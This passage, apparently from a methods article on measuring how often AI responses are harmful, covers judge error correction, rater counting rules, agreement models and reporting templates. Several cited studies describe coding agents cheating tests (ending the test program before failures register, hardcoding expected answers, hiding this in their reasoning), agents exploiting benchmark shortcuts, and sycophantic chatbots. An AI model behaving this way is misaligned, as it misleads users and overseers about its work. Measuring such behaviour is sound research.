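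The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same wherever it is used. Wulczyn and colleagues' classifier flagged 3.1% of comments by anonymous users and 0.5% of those by registered users. Correcting these rates with the classifier's overall sensitivity of 0.63 and false-positive rate of 0.34% would give about 4.4% and 0.3%, raising the ratio between the groups from six to more than ten. But when the researchers compared the classifier with human raters on each group's comments, the uncorrected rates were close to the human ones. The error rates probably differed between the groups, in which case the correction would have made the figures less accurate.

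### How uncertain a corrected rate is

Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from a limited number of human-labelled responses. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that covers this uncertainty as well as the usual sampling error in the measured rate. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected rate is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² · q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

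where *p* is the measured rate among *n* responses, θ is the corrected rate, q₁ and q₀ are the sensitivity and specificity, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless responses that people labelled.

Suppose the developer in the example estimated sensitivity from 100 harmful responses and specificity from 500 harmless ones. With Lee and colleagues' adjustments, the 95% interval around the corrected rate of 1.1% runs from 0% to 2.4%. More than nine tenths of the variance comes from the specificity term, so labelling more harmful responses would hardly narrow the interval. Using 5,000 harmless responses would narrow it to between 0.5% and 1.8%, but with five raters per response, labelling them would take 25,000 judgments.

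Because most of the judge's flags are false positives, a small change in specificity changes the corrected rate a lot. The corrected rate would be 2.2% if specificity were 0.99 instead of 0.98, and zero if it were 0.97.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrects for the errors of a judge that decided whether pairs of points from different reviewers were similar. The judge had correctly classified 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a specificity of 0.968, so the correction sets any measured rate below 3.2% to zero. The 95% interval for that specificity runs from about 0.91 to 0.99, so the right cutoff could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. The paper accounts for this uncertainty by randomly varying the judge's error rates when calculating its intervals.

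If a judge flags nothing, no correction can recover the harms it missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle customer transactions, describes a batch in which the judge flagged no defects and human reviewers confirmed 23. When the measured rate is zero, the correction formula gives zero or less, whatever the judge's sensitivity.

Comparing two models is harder because the judge's error rates can differ between them. Suppose 5% of responses are harmful for both an old chatbot and a new one, but the new one's harmful responses are subtler, so the judge catches 60% of them instead of 90%. With a specificity of 0.98 for both, the measured rates are 6.4% for the old chatbot and 4.9% for the new one. If the developer measured the judge's errors only on the old chatbot, the corrected rates are 5.0% and 3.3%, and harm appears to have fallen by a third.

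Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an error of this kind in real data. Two judges marked Gemma 3's and Qwen 2.5's answers to biology questions. Fiedler summarised each judge's accuracy as its sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. One judge scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Applying one set of error rates to both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

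*Prediction-powered inference* instead starts from the rate in a human-labelled sample and adjusts it for the difference in the judge's flag rate between that sample and the full collection. It was more stable in Fiedler's simulations, but it generally needs human labels for each model, which removes much of the saving from using a judge. Its estimate also depends on the counting rule applied to the human labels.

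*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected the rates in two experimental conditions separately. The 95% interval for the difference between the corrected rates ran from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points, and the paper concluded that it couldn't support a headline result.

These intervals treat the reference labels as fixed. *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues, 2026) also allows for disagreement between raters. A junior fact-checker labelled about 3,000 posts in each of four languages, and a senior one independently labelled a fifth of them. The researchers used the paired labels to simulate other possible labelling results and included that variation in their intervals. The choice of keywords used to find the posts could add more uncertainty than ordinary sampling did. Such an interval shows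 how much a rate might vary if the labelling were repeated, but not how much it would change under another counting rule.

### A sycophancy judge and three raters

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum whose users had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. GPT-4o judged each response and counted it as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong. Without any earlier conversation, sycophancy rates ranged from 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 73% for GPT 4.1 Mini.

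To check the GPT-4o judge, three people labelled each of 300 responses. The judge matched their majority label 81.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.63, while pairs of people agreed 75.2% of the time. A majority of three is easier to match than a single rater, so this gap doesn't show that the judge is more accurate than a person. If raters are interchangeable and vote independently, a fourth person would match the majority between 75% and 81% of the time. The judge is at or slightly above the top of that range, which is a good result.

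The majority labels are less secure. Pairwise agreement of 75.2% implies that the three raters split on about 37% of responses, so prevalence in the validation sample would be about 37 percentage points higher if one vote were enough than if all three were required. The judge would have scored differently against labels set by either of those rules, and Jain and colleagues might then have chosen other instructions for it.

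The published rates are the judge's raw rates. If its sensitivity and specificity were both 0.815 for every chatbot, the Rogan–Gladen correction would change 30% to 18% and 73% to 87%. The ranking would stay the same, but the range would be much wider. The overall agreement figure can't show whether the judge's errors are that evenly balanced.

### When one person provides the reference

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents that cheat their tests, for example by ending the test program before it can record a failure. It also examined whether an agent's written reasoning admitted the cheat, and counted the reasoning as deceptive if it hid the cheat or disguised it as legitimate. Three model judges labelled 491 cases, and one person labelled a random 150 of them.

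| Who judged | Cases | Deceptive | Agreement with the person | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 491 | 30.1% | 93.3% | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 491 | 34.8% | 89.3% | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.5 | 491 | 35.4% | 87.3% | 0.70 |
| Human rater | 150 | 24.0% | – | – |

The judges' rates and the person's rate come from different samples, so they aren't directly comparable. But the agreement figures and kappas cover only the 150 shared cases, and they imply that the judges marked roughly 28%, 32% and 34% of those as deceptive. Most of the gap therefore remains when the judges and the person label the same cases, and the judges had a lower threshold for deception than the person did.

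Hu and colleagues chose Claude as their main judge because it agreed best with the human rater, and their published rate for this model is Claude's 30.1%. A rater with a lower threshold might have agreed best with GPT-5.5, which would have made the published rate 35.4%. With only one human rater, nobody can tell how typical the actual rater's threshold was.

The study's main measure, the rate of cheating, depends less on judgment. A program counts as a cheat only if it contains one of three known tricks, passes the ordinary tests and fails a stricter set. Requiring all three is a unanimity rule for automatic checks. Researchers inspected 400 programs that met all three conditions, and every one was a cheat. They did not inspect the other programs, so the inspection can't show how many cheats the rule missed. Some models also wrote the expected answers directly into their programs, which isn't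 one of the three tricks.

### Two judges as a panel

A study that uses several model judges also needs a counting rule for their verdicts. In *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), seven AI agents worked on machine-learning tasks that each contained a shortcut that raised the agent's score on a public test but didn't help on hidden data. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged whether each of 1,258 runs had exploited the shortcut.

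The headline rate of 57.1% is a flag rate, the average of the two judges' rates. Other rules give different figures from the same verdicts. The rules differ most on one of the three tasks, where the data were pure noise and an honest agent could do no better than guess.

| Rule | All runs | Pure-noise task |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges must flag the run | 54.1% | 9.8% |
| Claude's verdict | 54.8% | 11.7% |
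| Average of the two judges | 57.1% | 16.3% |
| GPT's verdict | 59.4% | 21.0% |
| Either judge is enough | 60.0% | 22.9% |

The choice of rule changes the rate by about six percentage points over all runs, and more than doubles it on the pure-noise task. A small gain over guessing on that task could be luck, and Prasad and colleagues attribute the judges' disagreement to their different thresholds for how large a gain counts as cheating.

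Prasad and colleagues also report a rate of 57.9% among runs on which the judges agreed. This rate excludes disputed runs from the total, whereas requiring both judges to flag a run keeps disputed runs in the total and counts them as honest. The phrase "both judges agreed" could describe either method.

The judges agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.87 over all runs, but they could still share errors. People labelled 31 runs, chosen mainly because they were difficult. Among the runs with clear human labels, the judges agreed with each other on 23, and the human label differed from their verdict on five of those. Because the runs weren't a random sample, these figures can't be used to estimate the sensitivity and specificity needed to correct the measured prevalence.

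### Rare events among ChatGPT's users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how often people show signs of distress when they use the chatbot.

| Sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

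OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can greatly change estimates of such rare events, and that its own estimates might change significantly. It also acknowledged that it had to accept some false positives to detect a useful share of the real cases. The post doesn't include the detection system's sensitivity or specificity.

When rates are this low, even tiny error rates matter. If the system detects 80% of users with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags 0.01% of other users, the corrected rate is about 0.075%, close to the published figure. If it instead wrongly flags 0.05% of other users, the corrected rate is 0.025%. A check of 10,000 users without such signs would produce an average of one wrong flag at the lower error rate and five at the higher, so telling the two apart would take a very large human-labelled sample.

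The weekly figures add another threshold, because a user counts if any conversation that week contains the sign. People who use ChatGPT more therefore have more chances to be counted, whether correctly or by mistake. If a system judged messages separately and wrongly flagged one in 100,000, a person who sent 50 messages a week would have a 0.05% chance of a false flag that week. The definitions for suicide also differ, since the user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

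OpenAI also reported that clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether ChatGPT's responses were desirable, often in conversations selected for difficulty. Their agreement is not evidence about how accurately the system identifies users in distress, because that is a different label.

The vote threshold does matter for another OpenAI result, that clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. If two clinicians rated each response, they would disagree on 23% to 29% of responses. Counting a response as undesired when either clinician objected, rather than only when both did, would therefore raise the rate by 23 to 29 percentage points, and could also change the size of the improvement.

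## Choosing a counting rule and reporting it

The best counting rule depends on how the label will be used. In screening, a positive label sends the response to a reviewer. The any-rater rule suits screening because a false alarm takes only a few minutes to review, while a missed harm may reach many users. If the label goes straight into a published rate or a training set, nobody will catch the false alarms later, so a stricter rule is usually better.

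### Weighing misses against false alarms

Let R be the cost of missing a harmful response divided by the cost of wrongly labelling a harmless one. Labelling a response harmful is the cheaper choice if the odds that it is harmful are better than 1 to R. If v of n raters marked it and their errors are independent, those odds are

[π / (1 − π)] × [s / (1 − t)]ᵛ × [(1 − s) / t]ⁿ⁻ᵛ

where π is the true prevalence, s is the raters' sensitivity and t is their specificity.

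In the earlier example, true prevalence is 1%, sensitivity is 60% and specificity is 98%, so each yes vote multiplies the odds that an item is harmful by 30, and each no vote multiplies them by 0.41. With five raters, those odds are 1 to 119 after one yes vote, 1 to 1.6 after two and 45 to 1 after three. The any-rater rule is therefore best only if a miss is at least 119 times as bad as a false alarm. A 3-of-5 majority is best if the two are about equally bad, and 2-of-5 is best for every ratio between 1.6 and 119.

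The table gives the total cost of errors in 100,000 responses, counting each false alarm as 1.

| Cost of a miss | 1-of-5 | 2-of-5 | 3-of-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,522 | 467 | 325 |
| 20 | 9,717 | 2,121 | 6,356 |
| 200 | 11,560 | 17,788 | 63,496 |

Few developers can say exactly how much worse a missed harm is than a false alarm, but 2-of-5 is the best rule over such a wide range of ratios that a rough guess will often do. The prevalence of harm matters more than the exact ratio. If 20% of responses were harmful, the any-rater rule would be best once a miss was 4.8 times as bad as a false alarm.

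Shared errors also change which threshold is best. In the earlier variation, 4% of harmless responses are misleading and each rater marks half of those as harmful. Extra votes are then much weaker evidence of harm, because misleading responses also receive them. The any-rater rule becomes the best choice once a miss is about eight times as bad as a false alarm. If the two errors are equally bad, flagging nothing is better than using any threshold, since even among responses with five votes, 124 are harmless and 78 are harmful.

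The best rule for screening can be a poor one for estimating prevalence. When a miss is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, the any-rater rule is the right choice for screening, but it gives a measured prevalence of 10.5% when the true prevalence is 1%. A project can use the same votes to screen under one rule and publish a rate under another.

### The case for a majority vote

A majority vote is easy to explain, and anyone with the votes can check the result. A careless or malicious rater cannot get a response labelled harmful on their own. The rule also suits a task with one written policy, where a lone dissenter is probably mistaken.

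More elaborate methods often gain little over majority voting. In *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013) compared majority voting with their own statistical method on three language tasks with known answers. Majority voting was right on 90%, 93% and 99% of items, and their method on 93%, 94% and 99%. Klie and colleagues call majority voting a strong baseline, and one project they surveyed got better results from it than from a statistical method.

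For tasks with a right answer, the binomial formula also gives the number of raters needed to keep the error rate of a majority vote below a chosen limit. In *Minority Reports*, Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) set a maximum error rate for the combined label and look for the smallest odd number of raters that meets it. If each rater is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, it takes seven raters to bring the error below 5% and 13 to bring it below 1%.

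Liao and colleagues also save money by predicting which planned judgments will be in the minority and cancelling them. On two image collections, this removed over 35% of the judgments and kept more than 99.9% of the majority labels. The method is safe only if a project will never need more than the majority label, because cancelling likely dissenting judgments lowers the any-rater count and makes raters appear to agree more than the full group would have.

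### Adjudicating split votes

Adjudication suits small collections where each mistake matters a lot, such as a test set used to score many models. In the harm example, about 104 of every 1,000 responses get a split vote. An expert could read those in a few days at most, but would have to read more than 10,000 for a collection of 100,000.

Most of the harmful responses that a majority rule misses have two votes of five, so a labelling team can reduce the number of expert reviews by sending only the two-vote responses to an expert. That takes about 600 reviews per 100,000 responses.

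Experts aren't always right, and they don't all apply the same standard. Klie and colleagues describe TACRED, a collection of labelled relations between people, organisations and other entities. Its creators inspected 300 items and estimated that 6.7% of labels were wrong, but another team later checked the whole collection and put the figure at 23.9%. Klie and colleagues use the case to argue for larger samples, but a random sample of 300 would almost never be that far off by chance, so the two teams probably also differed about what counts as an error. A project that adjudicates should therefore report who adjudicated and what instructions they followed.

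### Estimating each rater's accuracy

A k-of-n rule gives every rater the same weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each rater's error rates even when nobody knows the right answers. Their setting was patient records compiled by fallible observers. The method goes back and forth between two unknowns, as the documentation from Toloka, a data-labelling company, sets out:

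1. Start with a guess at the chance that each item is harmful. Its vote share will do.
2. Treat those chances as correct, and work out how often each rater marks harmful items and how often they mark harmless ones.
3. Use those error rates, together with the overall prevalence, to recalculate the chance that each item is harmful.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 uses the odds formula above, with each rater's own sensitivity and specificity. For example, two of five raters marked the response about coming off an antidepressant. Assume that 10% of responses are harmful. If the two who marked it rarely give false alarms (sensitivity 90%, specificity 99%) and the other three miss half of all harms (50% and 95%), the response is 99% likely to be harmful. If the two often give false alarms (90% and 70%) and the other three catch most harms and rarely give false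 alarms (80% and 98%), the chance is under 1%. A k-of-5 rule gives the response the same label in both cases because it uses only the number of marks.

MACE, proposed by Hovy and colleagues, is a simpler related method. It assumes that a rater who tries always answers correctly, and that one who doesn't try answers from habit, for example by always choosing the first option. For each rater, MACE estimates the probability of trying. These estimates had correlations of 0.90 to 0.91 with raters' true accuracy, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for a rater's average percent agreement with the others. MACE is therefore useful for finding careless raters, even in a project that combines its labels by majority vote.

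Hovy and colleagues also let users leave out the items whose MACE labels are least certain. Dropping 10% of items raised accuracy from 93% to 95% on one task and from 94% to 97% on another. Dropping them may be worthwhile for training data, but it would distort a prevalence figure, because the uncertain items are the ones whose label depends on the counting rule.

Both methods depend on assumptions that safety labels can easily break, including one about how likely a response is to be harmful before any votes are counted. Dawid and Skene's method estimates this prevalence from the data, but MACE as published starts by giving each answer an equal chance, which assumes that half of all responses are harmful. With the rater accuracies in the harm example, that assumption gives a response with two harmful votes out of five a 98% chance of being harmful, when the correct figure at 1% prevalence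 is 38%. This may partly explain why MACE's counts for the sound recordings were so far above the majority's.

Dawid and Skene's method also assumes that raters err independently. In the example with misleading responses, it could fit the votes almost perfectly by putting the harmful and the misleading responses in one class, which raters mark about half the time. The estimated prevalence would then be about 5%, five times the true rate, and the estimated false-alarm rate would be zero. These errors could not be detected from the votes alone.

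### When raters differ in their values

The methods also assume that each item has one true label. If raters hold different values, a consistent minority looks the same as inaccurate raters. On a yes/no question, MACE's estimate of the probability that a rater is trying equals the rater's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. If a conscientious rater marks everything the majority considers harmful and also 30% of what the majority considers harmless, MACE would estimate that this rater doesn't try on 30% of items.

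*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) used a simulation to test how well methods for combining ratings recover the views of different groups. It simulated 150 raters, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, and gave each of 500 items five ratings. The two groups held opposite views on some items, and raters also made random errors. Majority voting, Dawid and Skene's method, MACE and two related methods all recovered the majority group's view well, but did worse on the minority's as the share of divisive items grew. This is unavoidable with a single yes/no label, because if the groups disagree on a fifth of items, a label that always matches the majority is wrong for the minority on that fifth.

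MACE's estimates of the raters' reliability also became less accurate, correlating at only 0.58 with their true reliability. Ivey and colleagues warn that a project could mistake good raters who disagree systematically for bad ones.

Their own method, NUTMEG, adapts MACE to estimate a separate true label for each group, and its correlation with raters' reliability was 0.81. The simulation favours it because the simulated raters behave as the method assumes, with one shared view per group plus random error. On real ratings, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's opinions about politeness better than those trained on majority labels. There was no significant difference for offensiveness.

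Separate labels also need enough raters from each group. In another simulation, where the groups disagreed on a fifth of items, NUTMEG recovered 92% of the minority's labels from five ratings per item when the minority made up 30% of raters. Copying the majority's label would have matched the minority's 80% of the time. When the minority made up 10% of raters, reaching 92% took more than 15 ratings per item. Recruiting more people from the smaller group is cheaper than adding raters at random.

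### Predicting individual raters and groups

A model can also learn to predict how particular people would vote. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) treats each rater's labels as a separate task for one classifier, so the spread of its predictions shows where raters are likely to disagree. In *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), Fleisig, Abebe and Klein try to determine whether a comment offends the group it targets, even if few of its raters belong to that group.

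They used Kumar and colleagues' dataset of comments, which includes information about each rater. One part of their system predicts which group a comment targets. The other predicts each rater's score from the comment, the rater's demographics and survey answers about their online experience. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average error in predicting the mean score of the targeted group's members was 0.59, compared with 0.76 for a system given no information about the raters.

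An error of 0.59 points can still move a comment across a cut-off. The system also identified exactly the right target groups for only 58 of 100 comments checked by hand. Fleisig and colleagues suggest using it to find comments on which the targeted group may disagree with the majority, and then asking people. They say it can't replace recruiting members of those groups, and that predicting a group's opinion risks treating its members as if they all think alike.

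Their results also offer some help to projects that don't want to collect sensitive details, since survey answers alone predicted individual scores as well as demographics alone did. A project with neither could group raters by how they agree with one another, as in *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026).

Oesterling and colleagues instead tried to recover the rules that raters follow by fitting a short list of rules to each rater's labels in DICES, the collection of provocative chatbot conversations. A rule might be that a reply is unsafe if the user makes a false claim and the chatbot changes the subject. Some raters' rules showed that they had judged the user's message when the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Others flagged replies that dodged a harmful remark without objecting to it, which the policy didn't clearly cover.

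The researchers also fitted rules to the majority label within each demographic group and compared them with the overall majority's rules. They propose adding the rules found only in under-represented groups to the majority's list and labelling a response unsafe if it breaks any rule on the combined list. This is similar to an any-rater rule with groups in place of individuals. It protects against one eccentric rater, because a group's rules reflect its own majority, but each added group can only raise measured prevalence. The proposal also gives no weight to a minority that finds a response harmless when the majority objects, which was common for posts about women and LGBTQ+ people in *ModelCitizens*.

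### Splitting a budget between items and raters

A project can postpone the choice of threshold by keeping the vote shares. Anyone can later apply a rule to them, train a model to predict them or compare groups. But vote shares are coarse when there are few raters, and each extra rater costs money.

In the *Forest vs Tree* simulations, Pandita and colleagues compared a model that answered as the human raters would with a version that had 30% random noise added. They looked for the smallest total number of votes needed to detect the difference reliably. They scored each model either by how often it matched the majority label or by how closely its answers matched the full spread of human votes.

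| Data | Score | Votes needed | Raters per item | Items (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | Majority label | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| DICES | Spread of votes | 500 | 80 | 6 |
| Toxic comments | Majority label | 2,500 | 1 | 2,500 |
| Toxic comments | Spread of votes | 1,000 | 120 | 8 |
| Offensive text, 21 countries | Majority label | 2,500 | 2 | 1,250 |
| Offensive text, 21 countries | Spread of votes | 1,000 | 140 | 7 |

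On every data set tested, 1,000 votes or fewer were enough for at least one way of scoring. The last column shows why this result doesn't apply to estimates of prevalence. Six conversations may reveal that one model is noisier than another, but they can't show how often a chatbot causes harm. If 10% of responses carry a label, the standard error of an estimate is about 2 percentage points with 200 responses and about 11 with eight. A project that needs to measure both prevalence and disagreement could assign three to five raters to most responses and 20 or more to a random subset.

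Even for comparing models, the recommended number of raters per item depends on the statistic. Pandita and colleagues found that five to seven raters worked best for the spread of votes on these three data sets when the goal was the narrowest confidence interval rather than the lowest p-value.

The simulations treated every vote as independent, although most raters label many items. A strict rater who reads 20 comments raises the count for all 20, so those votes carry less information than 20 votes from different people. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) corrected for this by resampling real votes and keeping track of who cast them. Ignoring the raters' identities made p-values too low, so differences between models looked more certain than they were.

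For the toxic comments, where the same raters had labelled batches of 20, the budget needed to compare models on the majority label rose from 500 votes to 2,500. For the spread of votes, it rose from 500 to 1,000, and the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20. In DICES, the budget for the spread of votes stayed at 1,000, but the best number of raters rose from 40 to 100. With a smaller difference between the models (20% noise), the DICES budget rose from 1,000 to 2,500, and even 50,000 votes were not enough to separate the models on the majority label.

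The figure of 1,000 votes is therefore optimistic for small differences and for projects with few raters. The 2026 results also weaken the case for using a single rater with majority labels, since that score required 40 raters per item on DICES even at the larger difference. All these figures come from resampled or simulated votes, and neither study collected new ratings to test its advice.

### A reporting template

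Klie and colleagues recommend releasing each rater's votes, but some projects can't do so for privacy or legal reasons, and few readers will use the votes to calculate prevalence under other rules. A short standard report can give readers most of what they need. The example below describes an invented project that checked a chatbot for dangerous medical advice.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sample | 1,020 responses, drawn at random from one week of conversations; 1,000 kept |
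| Raters and assignment | Five raters; each labelled every response without seeing the others' votes |
| Main rule | 3-of-5, chosen before labelling because the guidelines set a single standard |
| Flag rate by rater | A 3.8%, B 4.1%, C 4.5%, D 5.2%, E 12.0%; average 5.9% |
| Responses that only this rater marked | A 2, B 3, C 4, D 5, E 66 |
| Overall agreement | 93.6% between pairs of raters; Fleiss' kappa 0.42 |
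| Agreement on responses with at least one mark | 57.1% between pairs of raters |
| Dropped raters | None |
| Dropped items | 20 that lacked the user's question; keeping them would give 15.6% under 1-of-5 and 4.4% under 3-of-5 |

A second table gives prevalence at every threshold and agreement by vote share. To fill in its last column, five new raters relabelled all 150 responses with at least one mark and a random 300 of the 850 with none.

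| Votes | Responses | Prevalence if this many votes are enough | Harmful by the new raters' majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 850 | – | 0 of 300 |
| 1 | 80 | 15.0% | 4 of 80 |
| 2 | 30 | 7.0% | 9 of 30 |
| 3 | 16 | 4.0% | 10 of 16 |
| 4 | 12 | 2.4% | 11 of 12 |
| 5 | 12 | 1.2% | 12 of 12 |

The main figure is 4.0%, with a 95% interval of 3.0% to 5.4% for the sampling of responses. The any-rater figure is nearly four times as high, largely because Rater E cast 66 of the 80 lone votes in the table. Without E, it would be 8.4%. E may have noticed a kind of bad advice that the others missed, so it would be better to have a doctor read the 66 responses than to remove E. Hovy and colleagues point out that dropping the rater who agrees least with the others always raises the agreement score, whatever the quality of that person's work.

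If the five raters are treated as a random draw from a larger pool, the choice of raters gives the average flag rate a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, compared with about 0.5 from the choice of responses. Having the same five people label another 1,000 responses would reduce only the error from the choice of responses. Spreading the same number of votes over 20 raters, with five still reading each response, would roughly halve the error from the choice of raters.

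The original majority found 40 harmful responses and the new raters' majority found 46, so the rate changed little. But only 33 responses were on both lists. The rate is therefore much more repeatable than the label on any one response, which matters if the project also plans to train a filter on the labels. A check of 300 of the 850 unmarked responses found no harm, but up to about eight of the 850 could still be harmful by the new raters' standard.

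If space allows only one line, as in an abstract, the result could read, "4.0% of 1,000 responses were harmful by 3-of-5 vote (any rater 15.0%, unanimous 1.2%)."
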